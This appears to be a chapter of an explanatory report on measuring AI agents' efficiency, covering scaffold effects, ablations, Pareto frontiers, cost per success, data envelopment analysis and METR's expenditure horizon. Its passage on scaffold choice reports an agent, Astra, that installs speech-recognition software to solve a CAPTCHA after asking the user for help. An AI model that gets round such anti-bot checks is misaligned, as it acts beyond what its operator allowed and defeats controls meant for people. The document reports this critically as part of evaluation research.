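Whether to save trials or computing depends on what each trial costs. Suppose agent A needs 10 trials and $200 of tokens to find a good price, and agent B needs 100 trials and $20 of tokens. Their total costs are equal when a trial costs $2. B is the better choice below that cost and A is better above it, by a wide margin if each trial means a week of lost sales.

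Needing few trials matters most when each one is slow, costly or noticeable. A crop experiment can take a season, and more computing doesn't make the plants grow faster. Schwarzer and colleagues name healthcare and robotics as areas where experience is hard to collect. In both, a failed trial can also do harm that a lower score wouldn't reflect.

An agent that needs few trials may still run dangerous ones. Chollet lists risk efficiency separately from efficiency with experience, because the most informative experiment may also be the most dangerous. For example, an agent could learn a machine's breaking point in one trial by breaking it, or approach the limit in 20 careful steps. An evaluator who counts only trials would prefer the first method.

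When an agent runs trials on a real system, others can notice and respond. Competitors can see a shop's test prices, and a login page may lock an account after five wrong passwords. An agent that first practises on a private copy, where no one else can notice its trials, may need only one attempt on the real system. The evaluator should therefore count practice trials and real attempts separately.

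## Adjusting for tools and the software around the model

To practise on a private copy of a system, an agent needs somewhere to build it, such as a sandbox where it can run its own code. But an evaluator can't adjust for a sandbox by dividing the score by it, because a sandbox isn't a quantity.

Some tools make a task possible, as the credit card did for Luna's shop, and others save tokens. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a simple scaffold that gives a coding agent a log of its past moves in ARC-AGI-3's games. The scaffold came within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier one while using less than a quarter of the tokens.

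A tool can also work well for one model and badly for another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, traced one case to a missing time limit. In a minimal scaffold called PI, the command-line tool waits indefinitely for a command to finish. This rarely affects GPT-6 Astra, which sets its own time limit on most commands. Kimi K3 set none, started an image-editing program that never closed, and was still waiting when its 40 minutes ran out. Another scaffold, openJiuwen, stops a command after five minutes and reports the timeout. Kimi made the same mistake there, but identified the cause and passed.

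### Testing each model with each scaffold

A scaffold's effect on one model may not carry over to another, so the evaluator needs to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Li and colleagues did this with five models, four scaffolds and three benchmarks. For two of the models and two of the scaffolds, the table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each pairing solved.

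| Model | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 (57.1%) | 19 (30.2%) | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (49.2%) | 38 (60.3%) | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

A main effect is the difference between one model's or scaffold's average and the overall average of 31 tasks. It is +3.5 tasks for Astra, −3.5 for Opus, +2.5 for OpenHands and −2.5 for PI. If only the main effects mattered, Opus would solve 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks in OpenHands. It solved 36. The extra six are the interaction, the part of a result that depends on the pairing of model and scaffold. The interaction is also +6 for Astra in PI, and it is −6 for Astra in OpenHands and for Opus in PI.

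Here the interaction between the model and the software around it is larger than either main effect. Astra is better on average, but Opus beats it in OpenHands. OpenHands gives better results on average, though Astra does better in PI than in OpenHands.

Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so some of these differences are luck. If each result were a coin toss, chance would typically shift Opus's five-task lead in OpenHands by five or six tasks, so that lead could easily be an accident. Chance is a less likely explanation for how differently the two models responded to the change of software. Opus solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands, while Astra solved seven more. That is a swing of 24, when chance would typically produce about eight. But this is also one of the most striking contrasts in a large grid of results, so the true swing is probably smaller.

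The full grid shows that a developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Opus its highest score on two benchmarks, but Opus scored higher with OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4, and OpenAI's Codex never gave Astra its highest score. Higher spending didn't reliably improve results. Astra solved 38 tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, and 33 in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94 per task.

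Interactions between models and scaffolds take a lot of data to measure. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, compliance ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. One model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, ranged from 82.1% when it had to search for the policy to 93.6% when the scaffold added a reviewer. Even with 156 cases per pairing, the test for an interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but could be chance.

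*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that if evaluators use a scaffold on only one benchmark, they can't separate the scaffold's general effect from its fit with that benchmark.

### How much of the variation comes from the scaffold

With a complete grid and repeated runs, an evaluator can estimate how much each factor contributes. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They split each average score into parts:

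score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

Squaring each part and summing the squares over all runs gives its share of the total variation. On average across four types of task, the model accounted for 58%, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%.

These shares describe one set of models and scaffolds, so they aren't a valid basis for correcting scores on another test. On questions about long patient histories, Wang and colleagues found that changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold when they included all five models, but that the scaffold mattered more when they included only the three main models.

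Much of the scaffold's effect came from whether the agent delivered an answer at all. On the two types of task where Wang and colleagues measured this, a model's answer rate differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On questions it answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. An evaluator can make this effect visible by reporting the answer rate beside the score.

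It is unclear whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores from one coding benchmark, where GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, while the much newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the benchmark may have become too easy to show a difference, since Opus 5 lost 27 points on harder tasks when it was switched from OpenHands to PI. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on seven scaffolds and found that stronger models varied less between scaffolds under one pass mark (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full credit counted (+0.16).

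### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its private ARC-AGI-3 games in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold works with any provider's models and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The provider scaffold uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider scaffold |
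|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

At maximum effort, the provider scaffold added 36 points and cut the bill by a third. At low effort, it added 80 points. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes, which probably explains the standard scaffold's lower scores and higher costs. More effort helped a lot in the standard scaffold but hardly at all in the provider scaffold, where scores close to 100% left little room to improve. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the small differences within the last column may be chance.

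The bills also cover games that Astra failed, so they are only a rough guide to efficiency. A fairer comparison uses the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds. The provider scaffold used 49% fewer tokens on those.

ARC Prize uses the scores to measure different things. The standard scaffold compares models through the same minimal interface, while the provider scaffold tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The provider scaffold added 36 points to Astra's score, but without other models in comparable scaffolds, we can't tell how much of that gain depends on Astra's ability to use its preserved reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the higher score to the software.

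ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG scaffold, with a sandbox where it could write and run code. Astra built programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize regards the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair human baseline would need testers who have the same sandbox and probably know how to program.

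### Similar scores with very different token use

Changing the scaffold can alter the cost of a run while barely changing the average score. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can design working physical devices, mostly optical circuits. The researchers ran two models on 16 open-ended tasks, each in its developer's scaffold and in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one. Each run was limited to two hours and 40 simulator checks.

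| Model | Scaffold | Mean score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 39.3% | 21.22 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | mini-SWE-agent | 37.9% | 7.86 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 31.6% | 21.87 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 34.1% | 13.56 million |

Sol used 2.7 times as many tokens in Codex as in the other scaffold, for almost the same score. The margin of error on each mean score is about 13 points, so neither scaffold is clearly better for either model. Using the other scaffold may save proportionally less money than tokens, because the token counts include cached input, which is cheaper. It didn't save time, since Sol used nearly the full two hours in both scaffolds.

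Scores on some single tasks differed widely between scaffolds, which the averages don't show. With mini-SWE-agent instead of Claude Code, Sonnet's score rose from 0.13 to 0.80 on a device that separates four wavelengths of light and fell from 0.34 to zero on the eight-wavelength version. But each score comes from one run, and Sonnet's results on these two tasks also varied considerably when Momeni and colleagues ran it three times in Claude Code, so the differences are weak evidence that each scaffold suits a different kind of design.

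### One common scaffold or each model's best

The argument for a common scaffold is that it gives every model the same tools, instructions and memory, so developers can't raise a model's score by writing better software around it. ARC Prize wants to avoid results like one reported by The Decoder, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted scaffold and scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's designers already knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score probably depended heavily on the designers' knowledge of the game.

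However, the same scaffold can disadvantage some models more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI objected, claiming that Sol beat Claude Opus 5 once two settings preserved its reasoning and summarised older context. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface without features that Claude's interface already had. OpenAI's objection seems fair, because the two settings help the model keep track of its own earlier work and contain no knowledge of the games.

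A scaffold general enough for many benchmarks can also lower scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared a general scaffold with task-specific ones on two benchmarks. The task-specific scaffolds scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, though the general one was usually cheaper.

Using each model's best scaffold gives a fairer view of what the model can do, but a developer with more engineers can search harder for that scaffold. The search also inflates the score. If five scaffolds are equally good for a model and chance typically moves each score by 3 points, the highest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring it on another avoids this bias. *Harness-Bench* uses held-out tasks in this way to measure the gain from choosing a scaffold for each model instead of one for all.

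The highest-scoring scaffold may also encourage conduct that its operator doesn't want. In one task from Li and colleagues, Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. In PI and DeepSeek's scaffold, the run ended there with a score of zero. In openJiuwen, the scaffold automatically sent Astra a message to continue working. Astra then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got full marks, though many businesses would prefer an agent that stopped after asking the user.

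Publishing both scores helps buyers judge whether a result will carry over to their own software. The 36-point gap indicates that Astra's performance in a game like these depends heavily on how the software handles its memory. If the gap were small, the score would be more likely to carry over. ARC Prize now plans to report and label both scores. This roughly doubles the number of runs, so an evaluator who can run only one set should use the common scaffold to compare models and the best available one to find out what a model can do.

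The choice of common scaffold also matters. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares scaffolds by how close they bring each model to its own best result. By this measure, a scaffold that works fairly well for all the models can beat one that is excellent for a single model and poor for the rest.

### Removing one tool at a time

Comparing whole scaffolds doesn't show which parts matter. To find out, an evaluator can run the full scaffold, then switch off one part and rerun the same model on the same tasks with the same budget. The drop in score is what that part contributed, given everything else in the scaffold. Project Vend's second phase, in which Anthropic added several tools at once, would have suited this test well.

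Wang and colleagues built a scaffold with three features that can be switched on or off: summaries of older history, a plan that the agent sees at every step, and direct access to tools. Without direct access, the agent has to search for each tool and call it indirectly. The table shows the results for 24 hospital-administration tasks in a web browser.

| Setup | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
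| Full scaffold | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Change without summaries | −0.17 | −0.39 |
| Change without the plan | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| Change without direct tool access | −0.15 | 0.00 |

For GPT-OSS, the three losses add up to 0.50, although the full score was 0.18. The estimates are noisy, but the total can exceed the score because the losses can overlap. If an agent needs both the plan to keep going and the summaries to fit its history into memory, removing either one makes the run fail, so the same lost success is counted in both tests.

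When tools can replace each other, removing them one at a time understates their combined contribution. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with both a search tool and a browser, 55% with search alone, 50% with the browser alone and 10% with neither. Removing only the browser lowers the success rate by 5 points and removing only search lowers it by 10, for a total of 15, but removing both lowers it by 50.

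To divide those 50 points between the tools, the evaluator has to test every combination of tools and average what each tool adds across every order in which they could be added. Search adds 45 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, for an average of 27.5. The browser adds 40 or 5, for an average of 22.5, and the two averages add up to 50. Economists call each tool's average its Shapley value. The method requires eight setups for three tools and 1,024 for ten, so it is rarely practical for a large scaffold.

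A removal test is also easy to get wrong:

- The agent has to use the tool in the full version. At the models' normal memory limits, summaries came into play in only 2–5% of runs, so Wang and colleagues lowered the limit for this test.
- Any instructions that mention the tool should go too. Otherwise the agent may waste time looking for it. Wang and colleagues removed the planning instructions and reminders along with the plan.
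- A fall in token use may not be a saving. Without the plan, GPT-OSS used about a fifth as many tokens on the browser tasks, largely because it gave up sooner.

Someone deciding whether to keep paying for one tool can look at how much the score drops without it, and doesn't need the Shapley value. In the invented example, removing the browser would lower the score by 5 points, because the agent would still have search.

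## Comparing runs that used different mixes of resources

Removing a tool can change how many tokens and hours a run uses as well as its score, so two setups often differ in several resources at once. Suppose agents A and B do the same job equally well. A uses 2 million tokens and 8 hours, while B uses 4 million tokens and 4 hours. Someone with a tight deadline would prefer B, and someone with a small token allowance would prefer A. A third agent, C, gets the same result with 6 million tokens and 6 hours, so both people would prefer B to C.

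### What a Pareto frontier can rank

An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent beats it on one measure without doing worse on another. A and B are both on it, but C isn't, because B uses less of both resources. The method's main attraction is that an evaluator can rule out C without deciding how many tokens an hour is worth. But the frontier doesn't rank A against B or measure how far behind C is. It also becomes less selective as the evaluator adds measures, so C would be on it too if it needed the least memory of the three.

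A mix of agents can beat an agent that no single rival beats. Suppose agent D uses 3 million tokens and 7 hours per task. A is slower than D and B uses more tokens, so D is on the plain frontier. But an operator who gives half of the tasks to A and half to B uses an average of 3 million tokens and 6 hours per task, which is an hour less than D for the same number of tokens. This advantage applies only to averages. If every task has a seven-hour deadline, the mix misses it on the half of the tasks given to A.

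Picking the right model for each task would do better than mixing at random. *The Capability Frontier* estimates that ideal selection among 21 models and their repeated attempts would match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. This estimate assumes a selector that always identifies the right answer, so real savings would be smaller.

A frontier is also misleading if the agents' resources are measured in different units. *OfficePrism* (2026) plots success on office tasks against the number of steps. Kimi K3 in one scaffold scores about as well as agents in another scaffold and takes about half as many steps. But the scaffolds count steps differently, so the true saving could be larger or smaller.

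### Simple agents that matched elaborate ones

The case for controlling cost in agent tests goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which argued that a leaderboard based only on accuracy rewards whoever pays for the most attempts. For example, the programming system AlphaCode solved almost no problems on its first try, but over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

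Kapoor and colleagues retested three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. The elaborate agents debug their programs, explore alternatives or reflect on their mistakes. One of the simpler methods is called "warming". If the model's program fails the example tests, warming asks the model again, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the three cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Planning and reflection might still help on problems harder than those in HumanEval.

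Kapoor and colleagues say the choice between measuring dollars and measuring compute depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know which design is better may prefer to control for compute, because prices change and large companies can often serve models more cheaply. A buyer needs the actual price. The developer Mistral used the number of active parameters as a stand-in for cost, and its chart showed Mixtral 8x7B costing about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

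Even an accurate cost figure can be misleading if the test doesn't match real use. NovelQA gives a model all of its questions about a novel at once, so the model only has to process the book once. On this test, a system that retrieves relevant passages cost half as much as one that reads the whole novel. When Kapoor and colleagues asked the questions one at a time, as a reader would, the retrieval system cost less than a twentieth as much.

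### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A larger team, including Kapoor and Stroebl, applied this approach in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. On an average benchmark, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of accuracy and cost. The most expensive run was on that frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks.

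This frontier allows mixing and includes the option of using no agent, which scores zero and costs nothing. Without that option, the cheapest agent would always be on the frontier, even if it solved only 2% of tasks at $1 per task. If another agent solves 50% of tasks at $10 per task, an operator could run it on one task in ten and skip the rest, solving 5% of all tasks for the same average of $1 per task.

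Some agents with similar scores had very different prices. On a set of web tasks, GPT-5 in one scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another scored 40.0% for $1,577. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, Princeton University's *HAL* site lists o3 with tools at 9.2% for $111.11 and o4-mini without the tool scaffold at 9.2% for $1.74. The HAL team has paused adding new models, so the leaderboard is now more useful for its method than for choosing an agent.

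*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* says in its abstract that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but its detailed results show equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, we would expect about 18 to be lower by chance, and more than that to be equal or lower. The results are decent evidence that extra effort often failed to help, but not that it did harm. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is very little for an agent. Still, someone who pays for more reasoning and gets the same accuracy is worse off.

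### Pricing everything in dollars

The obvious way to choose between A and B is to put a price on each resource and add up the bill:

total cost = (price per million tokens × millions of tokens) + (price per hour × hours)

If a million tokens cost $10 and an hour costs $2, A costs $36, B costs $48 and C costs $72. If the token price stays the same but an hour costs $10, A costs $100, B costs $80 and C costs $120. A and B cost the same when a million tokens cost as much as two hours.

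Unlike tokens, time often has no list price. A rented processor has an hourly rate, but a late delivery might cost nothing or lose the whole contract. *MyAG* (2026), a framework for building agents, keeps the cost of running the model separate from the time its actions take. It notes that no protocol for measuring agents' efficiency is widely adopted.

Dollar cost also combines the agent's efficiency with the provider's prices. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the cheapest setup read 2.6 times as many tokens as OpenAI's Astra at medium effort, for about 2% of the cost. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that a large model used fewer tokens per task than a small one but cost 3.5 to 4.1 cents. At the small model's price per token, the same tokens would have cost less than one cent. The choice of unit can change which models are on the frontier. In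 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the team counted tokens, but only one when it counted dollars.

### Cost per success

Cost per success, which came up earlier with retries, also accounts for failed attempts. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate it from the chance of success:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

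At $2 per attempt and a 25% success rate, each success costs $8. If an agent never succeeds, its cost per success is infinite.

The cost-per-success formula assumes that attempts are independent, that failures do no harm and that checking for success is free. The last assumption favours cheap, unreliable agents. An agent that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time has the same $8 cost per success as one that costs $2 and succeeds 25% of the time. But if checking each attempt costs $3, the cost per success rises to $12 for the first agent and $20 for the second.

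Pooling tasks can hide the ones an agent can't do. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and an agent always solves half the tasks but never the other half. Its pooled cost per success is $2, yet it would never solve the second half however often it retried. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost for each problem separately, and use the cost of a human expert where that is lower. By this measure, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small model Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit addition. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the average was $2.85 per problem with o1 and $15.33 with Llama, presumably because the expert had to solve most of the problems that Llama couldn't.

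An agent can also have the lower cost per success and still be too unreliable for the job. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Qwen3.8-27B in 51.7%, so Qwen would have the lower cost per success if its attempts cost less than 78% as much as Opus's. But Opus passed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts, and Qwen only 10.9%. Qwen would have the lower cost per reliably solved task only if its attempts cost less than 23% as much as Opus's.

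### When prices change but the agent doesn't

When token prices fall, an agent's cost per success falls too, even if the agent hasn't changed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. Suppose an agent built on o3 cost $10 per attempt and succeeded half of the time. Its cost per success would have fallen from $20 to $4, moving it ahead of a rival that cost $8 per success.

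Most published figures for falling prices reflect both such cuts and the arrival of better models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Epoch AI found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. An evaluator can't use these rates to update the cost of an old run, because they don't track the price of a single model.

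This is another reason to publish raw token counts, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, since anyone can then apply current prices. To see whether agents have become more efficient over several years, an evaluator could apply one fixed price list to all the runs.

### Total factor productivity

Economists have a similar problem when they compare factories that use different mixes of labour and machinery. One solution is total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of all the inputs. A common version for two inputs would be

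productivity = output ÷ (tokens^a × hours^(1 − a))

where a is the weight on tokens, often their share of the total cost. If a is 0.5, the denominator is 4 for both A and B and 6 for C. A and B therefore tie, and C is 67% as productive. If tokens make up 70% of the cost, A's denominator falls to about 3.0 and B's stays at 4, so A is about a third more productive.

Because the weights add up to 1, this version assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both the tokens and the hours doubles the output. It also assumes that an agent can always make up for less time with more tokens. This second assumption is false for a job that includes five hours of training a model, which extra tokens can't shorten.

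### Data envelopment analysis

Data envelopment analysis compares agents without fixed weights. It draws on a distinction from Farrell's 1957 theory of production, which Erol and colleagues also use. A producer is technically efficient if it can't reduce an input without losing output, and price efficient if it uses the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. A and B are both technically efficient, but their price efficiency depends on what tokens and hours cost. Data envelopment analysis measures technical efficiency and gives each agent a score of up to 1.

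To score C, the evaluator would:

1. Shrink both of C's inputs, 6 and 6, by the same factor.
2. Check whether any mix of the tested agents can match C's output with no more than these reduced inputs.
3. Find the smallest factor for which such a mix exists. This is C's efficiency.

B matches C's output with 4 of each resource, and 4 ÷ 6 is 0.67. Adding some of A would only increase the hours, so C scores 0.67, meaning it could have used a third less of both resources. A and B each score 1. D, which was on the plain frontier, scores 0.92 because a mix of about 62% A and 38% B can do the same job with 8% less of both resources.

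In symbols, the evaluator gives each agent j a share λⱼ in the mix, which can't be negative, and finds the smallest θ for which

Σ λⱼ × inputⱼ ≤ θ × C's input, for every resource

Σ λⱼ × outputⱼ ≥ C's output

When agents produce different amounts, the score also depends on the assumed returns to scale. The earlier agent succeeds on 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 45% with 2 million. With constant returns, a 45% success rate should need only 1.125 million tokens, so the larger run scores 0.56. But constant returns also imply an impossible 120% success rate with 3 million tokens, so variable returns are usually the more sensible assumption for success rates. With variable returns, the shares in the mix must add up to 1, which rules out this kind of scaling, and the larger run scores 1.

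Variable returns can overrate agents, though. An agent with the lowest cost or the highest success rate automatically scores 1, unless another agent ties with it and does better on the other measure. *CP-Agent* (2026) used variable returns to score programming agents, with cost as the input and success rate as the output. Its own agent, the Reflexion agent and the DeepSeek model without an agent all scored 1.

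In effect, the method also gives each agent the weights that suit it best. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which compares models' use of energy and water, warns that this can inflate scores, so it scores each model with its rivals' weights as well as its own. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (2022) points out that the choice of resources also matters. Adding a resource to the comparison can never lower an agent's score, so an evaluator could make a wasteful agent look efficient by adding enough resources.

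The basic method does not account for luck. If B normally needs 5 million tokens and 5 hours, but its recorded run was unusually good, C's score should be 0.83 instead of 0.67. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that token use varies widely between problems, and examined how much it varies when an agent repeats the same problem. Averages over many runs are therefore much safer inputs than single runs.

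### Stochastic frontier analysis

Stochastic frontier analysis tries to separate luck from inefficiency. The evaluator fits an equation such as

ln(output) = b₀ + b₁ ln(tokens) + b₂ ln(hours) + v − u

to the results of many agents. Here v is luck, which can be good or bad, and u is inefficiency, which is never negative. Luck scatters results on both sides of the curve while inefficiency only pulls them below it, so the fit uses the lopsidedness of the results to tell the two apart. It also estimates the returns to scale. They are constant if b₁ and b₂ add up to 1, and diminishing if the sum is lower.

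In exchange, the evaluator has to assume the shape of the curve and the distribution of u, and needs far more data than three agents can provide. Luck may also be lopsided in agent tasks. One unlucky order can bankrupt a shop, while a lucky one might add only a little profit, so bad luck could show up in the fit as inefficiency. Runs with no output need separate treatment, as bankrupt runs did with log growth. Unlike economists, who usually can't rerun a factory's year, evaluators can rerun an agent to measure luck directly, which is probably more reliable.

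### Six resources without exchange rates

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EverMine*, track several resources without converting them into one unit. Their agents look for signals that predict cryptocurrency returns, and a run stops when it reaches any of seven limits:

| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Model cost | $10 |
| Submissions for scoring | 1,000 |
| Processor use | 16 core-hours |
| Output tokens | 10 million |
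| Model responses | 10,000 |
| Data written | 100 GiB |
| Active time | 48 hours |

They define progress through the joint budget as the largest share used of any of the first six. A run that has used $4 and 700 submissions and a run that has used $7 and 200 submissions are both 70% of the way through, provided that no other share is higher. Active time doesn't count towards progress because it partly depends on queues for the model and the scoring system.

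The researchers compared, at the same stage, agents that could save new skills and tools for later use with agents that had to keep the set they started with. At 80% of the joint budget, saving skills was slightly better with one model and slightly worse with another. The differences at the end were small enough to be chance.

Two runs at 70% progress can have very different dollar costs, so progress doesn't measure efficiency. The limits also act partly as exchange rates, since spending $1 moves a run as far as making 100 submissions only because of the limits the researchers chose. If they doubled the submission limit, the run with 700 submissions could drop from 70% to 40%. Dollar cost, one of the six resources, also combines several kinds of token using a fixed price list.

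### Success within limits

Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *AgentSLABench*, propose a score for buyers who have limits on time, cost and memory. It multiplies success by a penalty for each limit that the agent exceeds:

score = success × min(1, time limit ÷ time used) × min(1, cost limit ÷ cost) × min(1, memory limit ÷ memory used)

Under the paper's formula, an agent that succeeds but takes twice the allowed time scores 0.5, but according to its text, any run over budget scores 0. Evaluators need to state which rule they apply, because the formula suits a buyer who can tolerate some delay, while the stricter rule suits one with a fixed deadline.

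The formula gives no credit for unused resources, which can produce odd rankings. If we applied it with limits of 5 million tokens and 5 hours, A would score 0.63 because its run was long, and C would score 0.69 because it slightly exceeded both limits. C would rank higher despite using three times as many tokens.

The published results don't test the score much. All the specialised agents stayed within their limits on the five main tasks, so their adjusted scores were the same as their success rates. Each result comes from only three random seeds, and some confidence intervals run from 0 to 1. The paper is also inconsistent about how much of their limits the agents used. The retail agent took 142 milliseconds out of an allowed 180 seconds, which is less than 0.1%, but the paper gives 79%.

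### One number or several

The table applies these methods to the three original agents.

| Method | A | B | C | What the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto frontier | On it | On it | Off it | Resources |
| Bill at $2 an hour | $36 | $48 | $72 | Prices |
| Bill at $10 an hour | $100 | $80 | $120 | Prices |
| Productivity relative to B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Weights (equal here) |
| Envelopment score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Resources and returns to scale |
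| Within 5 million tokens and 5 hours | No | Yes | No | Limits |

C never does better than B, so an evaluator can reject C without computing a combined score. Choosing between A and B requires deciding how much tokens and hours are worth, which differs between users.

A single number is useful when someone has to make a decision or follow a trend across many agents. A company with known prices can rank 50 agents by cost per success in minutes, whereas a frontier might leave it with 15 candidates. But a reader can't recover the hours and tokens from the combined score, or recalculate it for a different deadline. A fast, expensive agent can also get the same score as a slow, cheap one. Publishing the amount of each resource beside the combined score avoids most of this loss, and takes little extra work if the evaluator kept a proper record of the runs.

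## Comparing agents with people at equal cost

Once an evaluator has priced an agent's tokens and experiments in dollars, they can also compare the agent with people by giving both the same budget. The size of the budget matters, since agents in RE-Bench did better than people under short time limits but worse under long ones. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent on a task.

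### Finding where the curves cross

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a problem with a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, on which people have made fairly steady progress.
2. Estimate how much people improve the score for each dollar of labour and experiments.
3. Run the agent on a large budget and record its best result at each level of spending, including the cost of tokens and of the computing its experiments use.
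4. Find the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people.

The invented figures below show an agent that starts quickly and then slows down, while people improve the program by 1% for every $2,500.

| Budget | Agent's improvement | People's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| $2,500 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| $3,250 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $5,000 | 1.4% | 2.0% |

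This agent's expenditure horizon is $3,250, but a sensible operator would stop well before that. Raising the agent's budget from $1,000 to $2,500 adds only 0.2 points, which people could provide for $500. The best agent budget in the table is $1,000, with people hired after that. This saves $1,500, because people would have charged $2,500 for the first 1%. METR thinks this saving reflects the agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to describe and estimate.

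The operator can't count on a second run of the agent for another cheap 1%. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks most of their apples on the first run, leaving few for the second. An agent's horizon will therefore be shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

### What people charge for a 1% speedup

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

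To find out what this progress cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They estimated that these took 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% because the model's estimates for the six records had been too low. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounds to $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly stable while training time roughly halved, so METR draws the human curve as a straight line.

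The true cost could be much higher, because the estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. METR also leaves out what people spent on processors, although it includes this cost for agents. That omission matters much less, because the same contributor spent about $3,000 on computing for all 18 records, or roughly $170 each, while 24 hours of labour costs $3,600.

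### What the agents achieved for $10,000

METR gave six models one run each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent could use 32 H100 processors and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

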